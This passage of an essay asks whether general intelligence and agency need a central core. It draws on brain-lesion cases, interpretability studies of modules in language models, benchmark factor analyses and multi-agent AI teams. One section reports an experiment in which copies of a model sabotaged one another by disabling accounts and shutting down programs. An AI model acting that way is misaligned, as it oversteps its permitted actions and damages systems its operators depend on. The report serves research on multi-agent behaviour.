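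He also remembered how people are supposed to behave. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio found that he could still think of several solutions to an awkward social problem and predict the result of each. In his own life, though, he could not choose well between the plans he produced.

The gambling test that Roca's team used comes from research on patients like EVR. People pick cards from four decks. Two decks pay well but sometimes bring large losses, and the other two pay less but leave the player ahead in the end. Healthy people gradually move to the safer decks, while people with damage like EVR's tend to stay with the risky ones. Among the conditions Roca and colleagues studied before schizophrenia, fluid intelligence failed to fully explain poor performance on the test only when the disease strongly affected the region that EVR had lost. The test also involves other abilities, including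 learning and switching, which may be why fluid intelligence could explain the results in their patients with ordinary frontal damage.

The region that EVR lost lies outside the MD network. Smith and colleagues count much of it as part of the default mode network, and damage to that network didn't predict problems in their patients. But their tasks came with a goal and an agreed idea of success, so patients didn't have to decide whether a task such as sorting hotel bills was worth doing.

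### Starting to act

The most extreme loss of agency is to stop doing things at all. People with damage to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes may lie awake without moving or speaking, even though they are able to do both. Neurologists call this akinetic mutism. In 1983, Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who fell silent after a stroke in this area, mainly on the left. After recovering, she said she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply.

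Damage to the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, can have a milder effect that is more informative about intelligence. In 1989 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described eight patients with such damage on both sides of the brain. They had lost their drive but largely kept their intellectual abilities. Laplane also wrote about a man who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on his lawnmower, unable to start mowing. He moved at once when his son told him to.

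The man knew how to mow a lawn and followed instructions as soon as he got them, but he had lost whatever normally lets a person act on an intention without outside help. He resembles Wentworth's planner, which has to be given a goal every time it runs.

Part of the MD network lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, close to where damage causes akinetic mutism, so starting to act may depend on that part. The network as a whole doesn't seem to have this role. Patients who have lost other parts of it get worse at puzzles without becoming mute, and damage to the basal ganglia can remove initiative even when the cortex is intact.

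### Whether the separation runs both ways

These patients kept much of their general intelligence but lost some of their agency. That might only mean that running a life is harder than solving puzzles, so mild damage affects it first. A double dissociation would also require people who have lost a lot of fluid intelligence but can still manage their affairs.

There are probably many. The people in their sixties who did the letter task had an average IQ of 91 on Cattell's test and 107 on vocabulary, and some of them ignored the sign throughout the first block. They had still volunteered for research and kept an appointment at the laboratory. Old habits and a diary can help people manage much of a familiar life, so this doesn't prove that their ability to pursue a new goal was intact.

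Smith and colleagues found something closer to a double dissociation in a group of patients. Damage to the MD network predicted lower fluid intelligence but not slower switching after a long run. Damage outside both the MD and default mode networks predicted slower switching, with a correlation of 0.56, but was only weakly linked to fluid intelligence. The researchers advise caution because the patients who were slowest to switch had no damaged region in common.

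The evidence therefore doesn't support assigning one mechanism to generality and another to agency, because agency itself has parts that can fail separately. EVR could act without being told to but chose badly, while the man with the lawnmower had a sensible goal and couldn't begin. General intelligence overlaps most with the ability to act on a new goal over the next few seconds. It overlaps much less with caring about the right things or returning to a plan an hour later, which coherent agency needs at least as much.

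However, all of these people developed their intelligence before they were injured. Perhaps a child has to pursue goals to become generally intelligent, even if an adult can lose the ability to pursue them and stay intelligent. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. Both grew up to score normally on intelligence tests, but neither could keep a job or plan for the future, and both depended on others to look after them.

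These are only two cases, and both children could still start things for themselves, though often unwisely. A child who never reached for anything might learn far less. But these children acquired ordinary general intelligence without ever having much coherent agency, which is hard to explain if intelligence and agency always develop together.

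## Whether language models develop modules, a core or both

Researchers can switch off any part of a language model, see what the model gets wrong, and switch the part on again, whereas doctors can't choose what a stroke destroys or restore it. If general intelligence needs a core, a model that can do sums, follow a story and predict what will float seems a good place to look for one.

A language model's overall design doesn't show whether it contains modules. Most language models are a stack of similar layers that process every subject. But Chemla and Nefdt (2024) point out in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that one large network could contain two separate smaller ones, plus a mechanism that recognises each kind of input and sends it to the right one. To find out, researchers have to look at what the parts do.

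### Finding the neurons behind a task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for modules in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which seems to depend on a different network in the human brain:

- Eight language tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are".
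- Twenty formal reasoning tasks, involving arithmetic, logic or short computer programs.
- Nine physical reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether an iron chain will sink.
- Nine social reasoning tasks, such as working out how someone feels after being shamed in front of a class.

A neuron in a language model is a small unit that produces a number, called its activation. Han and colleagues used a method called attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a task. Every problem comes in two versions that are almost identical but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The method has four steps:

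1. Run the model on the original problem and record the activation of every neuron.
2. Run it on the alternative problem and record the activations again.
3. Calculate how much the model's preference for the right answer (101 over 102) would change if a neuron's activation rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's two activations.

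score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for 86 + 15 and 1 for 86 + 16, and its gradient is 0.5. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Another neuron's activation may change by the same amount, but if it has no effect on the answer, its gradient is 0 and so is its score. A neuron therefore scores high only if its activation differs between the two problems and affects the answer.

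The smallest of the six models has more than a million of these neurons, and testing them one at a time would take too long. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once, but less accurately, because it assumes that the effect of changing a neuron's activation is proportional to the size of the change. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the problems in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

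### Separate neurons for separate domains

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both of their lists divided by the number on either list. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, tasks share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. A program that grouped the tasks using only these overlaps nearly recovered the four domains.

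The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect the model's accuracy. While the model did one task, they replaced the activations of the top neurons for a different task with those the neurons would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

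| Source of the altered neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Language and physical reasoning show a double dissociation, which is visible in one model's free-form answers about how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept indoors. When the researchers switched off the model's language neurons, it made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they switched off its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote well-formed sentences but got the physics wrong.

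Han and colleagues found that similarity of wording reproduced the four domains much less well than the neurons did, which suggests that the groups don't only reflect shared vocabulary, such as mentions of people in social problems and objects in physical ones. They also ran the method on GPT-2, a much smaller model that handles the language tasks but fails at the reasoning ones. The method separated language from everything else in GPT-2 but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, although the model can represent the meanings of social and physical words. But GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which weakens the comparison because the method had little to measure.

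Even so, this is good evidence that language models develop modules. A general learning rule produced them, as the learning view predicts, without evolution or deliberate design. Saving energy can't explain the modules, since models aren't penalized for having more active neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different kinds of processing from interfering with each other and keep the model from damaging one ability while it learns another.

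### What attribution patching can miss

The same results provide very little evidence about whether the models also have a core. A neuron that helps the model keep track of having to add might have an activation of 4 for both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Its score would then be (4 − 4) × gradient = 0, however important it is to the model's answer. A mechanism that selects the next step would probably work the same way in both versions of such a problem, so it could be essential and still never appear on a list. The second experiment can't detect it, because the researchers altered only neurons that were already on a list, and replacing a 4 with a 4 would have no effect anyway.

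Brain imaging doesn't have quite this problem, because researchers found the MD network by comparing hard tasks with easy ones. The two versions of each problem here are about equally hard, so comparing them removes the difference in difficulty that identifies the network in people.

Han and colleagues also measured only feed-forward neurons, which process one position in the text at a time. Attention, another part of the model, carries information between positions. When the mover's start date changes, the new date has to reach the calculation of her rent, and in a language model much of that transfer would happen through attention. A mechanism for coordination could therefore lie mostly in attention. The researchers also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, so they could have missed a mechanism that operates earlier in the text.

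The tasks are similarly limited. The 20 tasks used to represent the MD network all involve formal reasoning, but in people the network also responds when they remember locations or hold back an obvious response. If neuroscientists had tested it only with sums and logic, they might have called it a formal reasoning module. To show that part of a model is domain-general, researchers would have to test it on tasks from every domain.

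The results also suggest some shared machinery. In a model with two million neurons, two random lists of 2,000 would have about two neurons in common, while the lists for tasks from different domains shared about 120. Some of these shared neurons may do something as routine as preparing an answer in the right format. The separation also weakens as the lists get longer. When the researchers took the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap across them. In one model, altering that many neurons lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by 17 points outside it.

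Han and colleagues reasonably conclude that the most specialised neurons are at the top of each list. Longer lists also overlap more by chance, and altering 5 per cent of a network could do general damage. But a 17-point drop is large enough that domain-general machinery is still a serious possibility.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The pattern appeared in each of them, so it probably isn't a quirk of one company's training, but it could change as models improve.

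### Circuits and a shared backbone

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) included attention in its search and found a much less clear division. The researchers looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model, even when all the other connections carry values from a different problem. Each circuit had to keep at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

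Five of their tasks tested the form of language, such as agreement between subject and verb. The other five required more than that, such as remembering which box contains an apple. If the models had one module for the form of language, the circuits for the first five tasks should overlap heavily. The median overlap was 15 per cent between two tasks about form and 11 per cent between a task about form and one of the others, so there was hardly any division between the two groups.

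A different measure gave more support for modules. When Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to perform another, it generally did poorly. But circuits for the form of language did better on each other's tasks than on the rest, and they separated clearly from the other circuits when the researchers compared neurons instead of connections.

This conflicts with Han's finding that language tasks share many neurons, though the two studies differ in their tasks, models and ways of choosing neurons. It doesn't conflict with Han's division among kinds of reasoning, which Hanna and colleagues didn't test.

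Hanna and colleagues also found a possible shared mechanism. Every circuit used every feed-forward block in the model, and most of the connections common to all the circuits ran between these blocks. The researchers call this an "MLP backbone", after the technical name for the blocks. Without it, the circuits were at most half their original size.

The backbone is domain-general in that every task uses it, but that doesn't make it a core in any interesting sense. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks may use different ones, as Han's results suggest. Like the 1,560 transistors that all three games needed on the simulated chip, the backbone may be indispensable without revealing any procedure, and researchers still disagree about what the blocks do. The search for circuits, like attribution patching, can also miss a part that behaves identically on both versions of a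 problem, because leaving it out of the circuit doesn't change the result.

### Searches based on brain imaging

Another approach copies brain imaging more directly by using a localizer, a pair of conditions that differ in one respect, such as sentences and lists of made-up words. Researchers record which units in a model respond more to one condition, switch those units off and test what the model can no longer do. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and three colleagues found language units this way. Switching off these units seriously damaged performance on language tasks, but Han and colleagues describe the results for reasoning as mixed.

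Even the language result may be weaker than it seems. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few units in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A localizer tends to pick these units because of their size, and setting them to zero can ruin a model's output whatever they normally do.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) checked the method with better controls in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. To find units resembling the MD network, they compared the models' responses to hard and easy sums. To find units for social reasoning, they compared responses to stories about people with false beliefs and stories about out-of-date photographs. They then set the most responsive 1 per cent of units to zero and compared the damage with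 the effect of doing the same to random units and to the least responsive ones.

The most responsive units were not reliably more important than the others. On one set of mathematics problems, switching off the least responsive units reduced performance the most.

On all three tests of social reasoning, switching off the units found with hard sums did more harm than switching off the units found with stories about false beliefs. It is more likely that the localizer failed to find the units that matter than that it found a core. A core would explain why units that respond to difficulty in mathematics also contribute to social reasoning, but it should support mathematics too, and switching these units off did no clear extra harm to mathematics.

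AlKhamissi and a different group have since produced a clearer map, though it leaves the main question open. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026), they arranged a model's units on an imaginary sheet and trained the model so that neighbouring units would respond similarly. Groups of units formed that resembled several networks in the human brain. One group responded more to multi-step arithmetic than to questions about beliefs or photographs, and the researchers compare it to the MD network. Its average responses to the two conditions differed by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for the language group and 0.15 for the social reasoning group.

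A group that responds more to arithmetic than to stories could be an arithmetic module. To resemble the MD network in the relevant way, it would also have to respond more to hard stories than to easy ones. Han and colleagues add that this work didn't test whether the groups overlap, or whether reasoning depends on them.

### Models with experts built in

Many recent models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Developers use this design mainly to save computing power, since only part of the model runs for each token. That saving doesn't require experts to specialize by subject, with one handling physics and another handling social life.

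*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, a 2026 paper by AlKhamissi and others, deliberately gave a model's experts specialisms like those of brain networks. According to Han and colleagues, the model reasoned as well as before, and people found it easier to interpret and steer. So dividing a model into recognisable specialists doesn't have to make it less capable.

This doesn't quite show that specialists are enough, because the router handles every token, whatever its subject. It does the job of the sorter that Fodor thought a modular mind would need. If it sent everything to the wrong expert, the model would presumably fail in every domain, so a router might count as a core on a loose definition. But it only chooses which expert to use, so it could work in a system without goals, as could the shared pool of information in Barrett's enzyme model.

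### The general factor across models

Other researchers compare many models' scores on many tests, as psychologists do with people, and find a general factor stronger than the human one. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard that, as of July 2026, had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations (each is one model at one setting, such as high or low effort). Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79 per cent of the differences in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and 10 benchmarks, with one factor accounting for 75 per cent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60 per cent.

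None of this requires a core. Suppose every AI company sells a box containing three unrelated programs, one for law, one for chemistry and one for coding. Companies with more money spend more on all three. If spending contributes 3 units of variance to each score, and luck with each particular program contributes 1, then any two scores correlate at

3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

These boxes would show a strong general factor, even though the programs inside them share nothing but a budget. Thomson's sampling theory, by contrast, requires different tests to use some of the same processes.

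Real models differ in much the same way. Larger ones, which take more computing power to train, tend to be better at nearly everything. Kearns (2026) found one dominant factor behind 19 reasoning and language tasks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

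Kearns then included size in the statistical model and allowed for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom of a scale. Two large factors, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent of the variation that the tasks share, replaced the dominant one, which had accounted for 72 per cent. Allowing for the flattening alone produced almost the same result (41 and 37 per cent), so adding size made little difference. Whether a dominant factor appears can therefore depend partly on how researchers treat the scores.

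Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. These accounted for about half of the differences between models on the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 per cent to just under 60. In a similar analysis by Krakauer of 19 models and 5 benchmarks, the main component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been breaking up since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. That argument rests on only four models, and Zhu's larger and later sample still has a dominant factor.

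Much of the general factor remains after these adjustments, but it needn't come from a core. As Krakauer notes, models learn from much of the same text, and companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Some developers may also be better than others at training. But if newer models do better because they have better cores, adjusting for date removes the evidence for those cores.

Factor analysis describes differences between models, whereas a core would be a mechanism inside each model. Han's results show why this distinction matters, because scores on unrelated benchmarks can rise and fall together across models even if each model handles the subjects with largely separate neurons.

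Zhu's analysis also bears on whether generality and agency are the same thing. Four of the 12 benchmarks represent paid professional work or jobs with many steps, such as operating a computer through typed commands. These four didn't form a factor of their own, as they might have if the ability to do such work were quite separate from general ability. Models that do well on exam questions tend to do well on this kind of work too.

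That is some evidence that the two go together in current models, but it doesn't show that one mechanism produces both. Companies have been training their models for both at once, so both would improve with each release even if they had separate causes.

### An experiment that could find a core

None of these studies looked for a component with all three properties that would identify a core: unrelated domains all depend on it, hard problems depend on it more than easy ones, and the model can still produce grammatical sentences and recall simple facts without it.

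To look for such a mechanism, researchers could start by inventing rules that no model has seen, such as the laws of an imaginary physics or the manners of an imaginary country. An easy problem would require one rule, while a hard one would require the model to combine four rules and then drop one when a later sentence cancels it. Both kinds of problem should be equally long and need the same kind of answer, so that they differ mainly in how much the model has to organise.

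Next, the researchers would look for parts of the model, including attention, that matter more for hard problems than for easy ones. They could replace each part's activation with its average over many unrelated texts. This would still detect a part that does the same thing for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, because that part probably does something else when the model processes a recipe. Hanna and colleagues warn that average values can also disturb a model in unnatural ways, so the researchers would need to compare any damage with the effect of replacing random parts whose activations are just as large.

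The decisive step would be to find these parts using some domains and test them on others. Suppose the researchers find them with formal and physical problems, then switch them off during social ones. These invented results show what they might see:

| Likely explanation | Fall in accuracy on grammar | On easy social problems | On hard social problems | On hard formal problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
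| A core | 1 point | 5 points | 40 points | 42 points |
| A formal reasoning module | 1 point | 1 point | 3 points | 42 points |
| Machinery that all text needs | 45 points | 44 points | 48 points | 50 points |

The first pattern would be strong evidence for a domain-general mechanism, but that mechanism might still be a shared store of information rather than a planner. To find out, researchers could ask a model to plan a journey twice, first as cheaply as possible and then as fast as possible, and copy the suspected core's activations from the first run into the second. If the model switched to planning the cheapest journey, and similar transfers worked for cooking, coding and settling a quarrel, the mechanism would be close to the retargetable planner that Wentworth and Ruthenis describe. The test would also show how long the new goal lasts. If the model followed it for only one step before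 returning to the old one, it would have a general planner without much coherent agency.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. A model might have several copies of the mechanism, so switching one off would do little harm. The leading models also write long notes before they answer a difficult question, whereas the models in Han's experiment had to answer immediately. If a model organises its work by writing down a plan and reading it back, there may be no group of neurons that looks like a core, even though stopping the model from taking notes would hurt its performance on hard problems in every domain. Researchers would then have to treat the notes as part of the mechanism.

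## Whether systems assembled from separate parts can act as one agent

If a model's written notes can be part of the mechanism that solves a problem, so can the other programs it works with. Developers now build many AI systems by connecting separate parts, and they can read everything that passes between the parts, which nobody can do with a brain. These systems therefore offer a fairly direct test of whether a collection of parts can have general intelligence or pursue a goal.

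### Services and agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that broad ability could come from a growing collection of services, so highly capable AI does not have to resemble a mind with goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is a service, even if it is better than any human's and requires detailed knowledge of history and engineering. The woman moving for her new job could use one service to read the lease, another to compare commutes and a third to do her budget, and none would need the goal of completing her move.

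Drexler allowed that people would build agents. In a sentence quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he treats them as one kind of product rather than a "natural or necessary engine of progress".

The writer Gwern takes nearly the opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay argues against a proposal to keep AI safe by letting it only calculate and inform, while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that such tools would be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents. An agent can decide which page to read next, which experiment to run and when it knows enough to stop, and it can learn to make these decisions better, while a tool that has to leave them to a person gets no practice at making them.

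Gwern was right that people would want agents. But most of today's agents still fit the definition of a service, because someone gives them a task and they stop when they finish it. Much of their knowledge also comes from learning to predict text, before anyone turns the model into an agent.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, develop Drexler's idea into what they call the patchwork hypothesis. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. In their example, agent A has to produce a financial report, which no agent in the network can do alone. It asks B to find company filings, C to extract the figures and D to analyse the trends, and then combines the results.

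Such a network might also have goals that none of its members has. For example, a company can pursue a larger market share while its accountant only wants to finish the accounts. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work. It might not need an orchestrator if agents could find and hire one another.

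The financial report example doesn't show that narrow agents are enough. Agent A has to know which jobs the report requires, which agents can do them and how to combine the results. This is the input problem again, and the example solves it by giving A a broad understanding of the whole task. If adding an orchestrator made a network general, there would be good reason to call the orchestrator the network's core.

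### Where an agent keeps its goal

A typical agent is a language model that a simple program calls again and again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe the loop formally. In words, it is

next action = model(history)

new history = old history + action + result

The history begins with the task. Suppose the woman asks an agent to book a removal van for the 14th for less than £400:

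1. The program sends the model her request and a list of tools, such as web search and email.
2. The model writes a request for a search. The program runs the search and adds the results to the history.
3. The program sends the model the whole history. The model writes an email to the cheapest firm, which replies that it charges £350 but is free only on the 15th.
4. The program adds this reply and calls the model again. Her request is still at the top of the history, so the model can tell that the 15th is no use, and it tries another firm.
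5. The second firm offers the 14th for £380. The model books it and reports back, and the program stops.

The model's parameters don't change during the job, and it does nothing between calls. If the date in the request had been the 15th, the same model would have accepted the first offer. The text contains the goal, the model works out what the goal requires, and the loop keeps feeding the goal back to the model until the job is done. The model therefore resembles Wentworth's planner, and the loop does for it roughly what the son did for the man who stood at his lawnmower.

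A long job can produce more history than the model can process. If the program then deleted the oldest entries, it would delete the request first. Developers can prevent this by keeping the request in place, or by having the model write summaries and notes to a file.

In a larger system, an orchestrator can give parts of the job to copies of the same model. Each copy has its own loop, and its history begins with the part it was given. A copy collecting quotes for the 14th won't have the woman's new start date unless another part of the system passes it on. The system can therefore pursue a goal that most of its parts have never received.

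*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, shows that different instructions can be enough to make identical copies of a model work against each other. In one experiment, researchers gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same program. They told each copy to use a different programming language and didn't mention the others. With every model they tested, the copies began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down each other's programs.

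But the instructions don't explain how the conflicts ended. With Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Nobody had told the copies to make peace. Training must therefore have given the models different tendencies in how they pursue a goal and when they give it up, so an agent's behaviour depends on more than its written instructions.

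### One agent or several

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents discussed the task with one another. The fourth combined an orchestrator with some discussion. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget.

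| Task | Success of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can study regulation while another reads company filings, but in Minecraft each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the right places and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the stock of materials, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

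A single agent can see the whole history, whereas a team has to compress what each member knows into messages. The woman's move is more like the Minecraft task than the financial one, because a new start date affects everything else. In a single agent, though, such a fact gets from one part of the problem to another largely through the history, which is not a planner.

The experiment gave each attempt an average of 4,800 tokens, so conversation between agents used up the budget. Two of the six tests had 20 problems per configuration, and the models are now old. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* noted that many such teams relied on elaborate prompts, and expected developers to start training models for teamwork. The results are therefore better evidence about which tasks are hard to divide than about how well teams could eventually perform.

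Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web task. With models from all three companies, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse. If a team's intelligence lay mainly in its planner, a strong orchestrator should have helped more than strong workers. But this was only one task, and finding information may not need much planning.

Anthropic tested more directly whether a group can reason as well as one agent. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Connecting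 capable reasoners is therefore not enough to make a capable group, although stronger models can bring a group much closer to the accuracy of a single agent.

Groups also did badly when they had to build something with many connected parts. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to create a fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Some of the newer models avoided conflicts mainly by rarely working on the same files.

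Searching for security flaws was much easier to divide among agents. A team of 45 agents found 266 flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas the separate agents had to search, and within those areas both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. All 45 agents started with the same instructions but came to specialise in different kinds of flaw, so specialised parts can emerge from identical general ones.

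### A thousand agents and one theorem

Coordination overhead doesn't set a fixed limit on the size of a team of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members. In the same month, Anthropic described a successful team of 1,000.

That team worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of its model Claude formalised the proof in 11 days in August 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean with occasional direction from one researcher.

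Their early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University designed. It keeps a map of the proof, with the final theorem at the top and links from each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. An agent can ask which unproved statements are ready, work on one and return the result.

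An agent could therefore contribute without keeping the whole project in its own history. Like the shared pool in Barrett's enzyme model, the platform makes no plans itself. Its success is good evidence that coordination can turn a group of agents into a working team, although Anthropic did not run a controlled comparison with and without the platform.

The team also corrected itself. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, the agents found that one statement was false. They corrected it and, less than three hours later, had proved the whole branch that depended on it. The team as a whole looks like an agent by the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, because it changed what it did when its actions would no longer lead to the theorem.

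The only mathematics the humans wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the goal. They also offered encouragement and occasionally set priorities, such as asking for a particular theorem soon. But the agents could follow a published proof based on the work of Wiles and other mathematicians, build on a large library of formal mathematics and adapt 106 files from earlier projects, so the run tested sustained work towards a goal much more than discovery. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

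In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) removed both Prove2Me and the researcher's direction. One lead agent and 999 helpers, running a newer model, finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The team did not need Prove2Me, but it still had a shared record in an ordinary database, which the agents used to claim tasks and exchange notes.

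This team started with more mathematical help. The humans gave it the theorem, 59 milestones towards it, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the definitions, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. The humans also chose the lead. The milestones partly ordered the subgoals, and the lemmas must account for part of the saving.

During the run, a program sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. They resemble the deadlines and promises that bring people back to their goals. Nobody tested whether the lead would have stopped without them, so the run doesn't show how much of the team's persistence came from the model.

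Both teams also had Lean, which rejects any proof with a faulty step, so their agents could safely build on one another's results. The game builders had no equivalent check, because a game can run perfectly and still be dull or confusing, and no program can reliably detect that.

### What narrow parts have achieved

These teams show that many separate loops can act as one agent for days, but every member was already a general model, so they don't show that narrow parts are enough. Similarly, if a thousand doctors ran a hospital well, that wouldn't show that a thousand people who each knew one medical fact could do it.

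This is also a difficulty for Drexler's account. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that his report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then use for many purposes. The report gave the impression that developers would train a model from scratch for each task in the economy. Many AI services exist, but a great many of them now use the same few general models.

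Systems made only of narrow parts have done much better at pursuing goals than at being general. Self-driving cars of the 2010s typically had separate software for recognising objects, predicting how they would move and choosing a path. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, began carrying members of the public in Phoenix in cars with nobody at the wheel. Such a car keeps the same destination for the whole journey and finds another route if a road is closed. It is an agent by any ordinary definition, but it cannot do tasks unrelated to driving.

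IBM's Watson had a wider range. In 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* by combining more than a hundred techniques for analysing questions, finding possible answers and weighing the evidence for each. It could answer quiz questions on almost any subject, but it could do little else. IBM later tried to turn Watson into an adviser on cancer treatment, with disappointing results.

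Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972, had a planner that could work towards many different goals. When told to push a block off a platform, it could fetch a ramp, roll up it and push the block off. But it worked only in a few specially prepared rooms, because people had to supply the concepts and rules it planned with, much as Ruthenis would expect.

Narrow parts can therefore produce an agent, which counts against half of the original intuition. The other half has held up better, since nobody has built a general system by connecting narrow ones by hand. But developers had much less reason to keep trying once general models worked. Those models may themselves contain many specialised mechanisms, as Han and colleagues found, so the failures may show only that people are bad at designing the parts and connections that training can produce.

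## When coherent agency appears in AI

Waymo's cars navigate to a destination without being generally intelligent, while the language models of 2023 could discuss almost any subject but rarely worked towards a goal for long. Generality and agency can therefore appear separately, at least in weak forms. The three positions on general intelligence imply different predictions about what will happen as AI systems become more general.

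On the core view, coherent agency should appear abruptly. A model that acquired a general planner, perhaps as quickly as Ruthenis feared, could use it for every kind of work. It should become able to carry out long projects in software, law and biology at about the same time, even if its developers had trained it in only one of them.

On the specialised-parts view, a system can become very general and still lack agency until someone builds it in or trains for it. Getting better at exam questions wouldn't make the system more persistent. Agency should appear when developers add loops, memory and practice at long tasks.

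On the learning-or-coordination view, agency should grow gradually and unevenly. A model would learn to persist at the kinds of work for which training rewards persistence, and some of that persistence would carry over to similar work. This is hard to distinguish from what the specialised-parts view predicts, because developers have been adding agency to their models bit by bit, which would also make it grow gradually. The core view is easier to test, since only it predicts that long tasks of unrelated kinds will become possible all at once.

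### How METR measures long work

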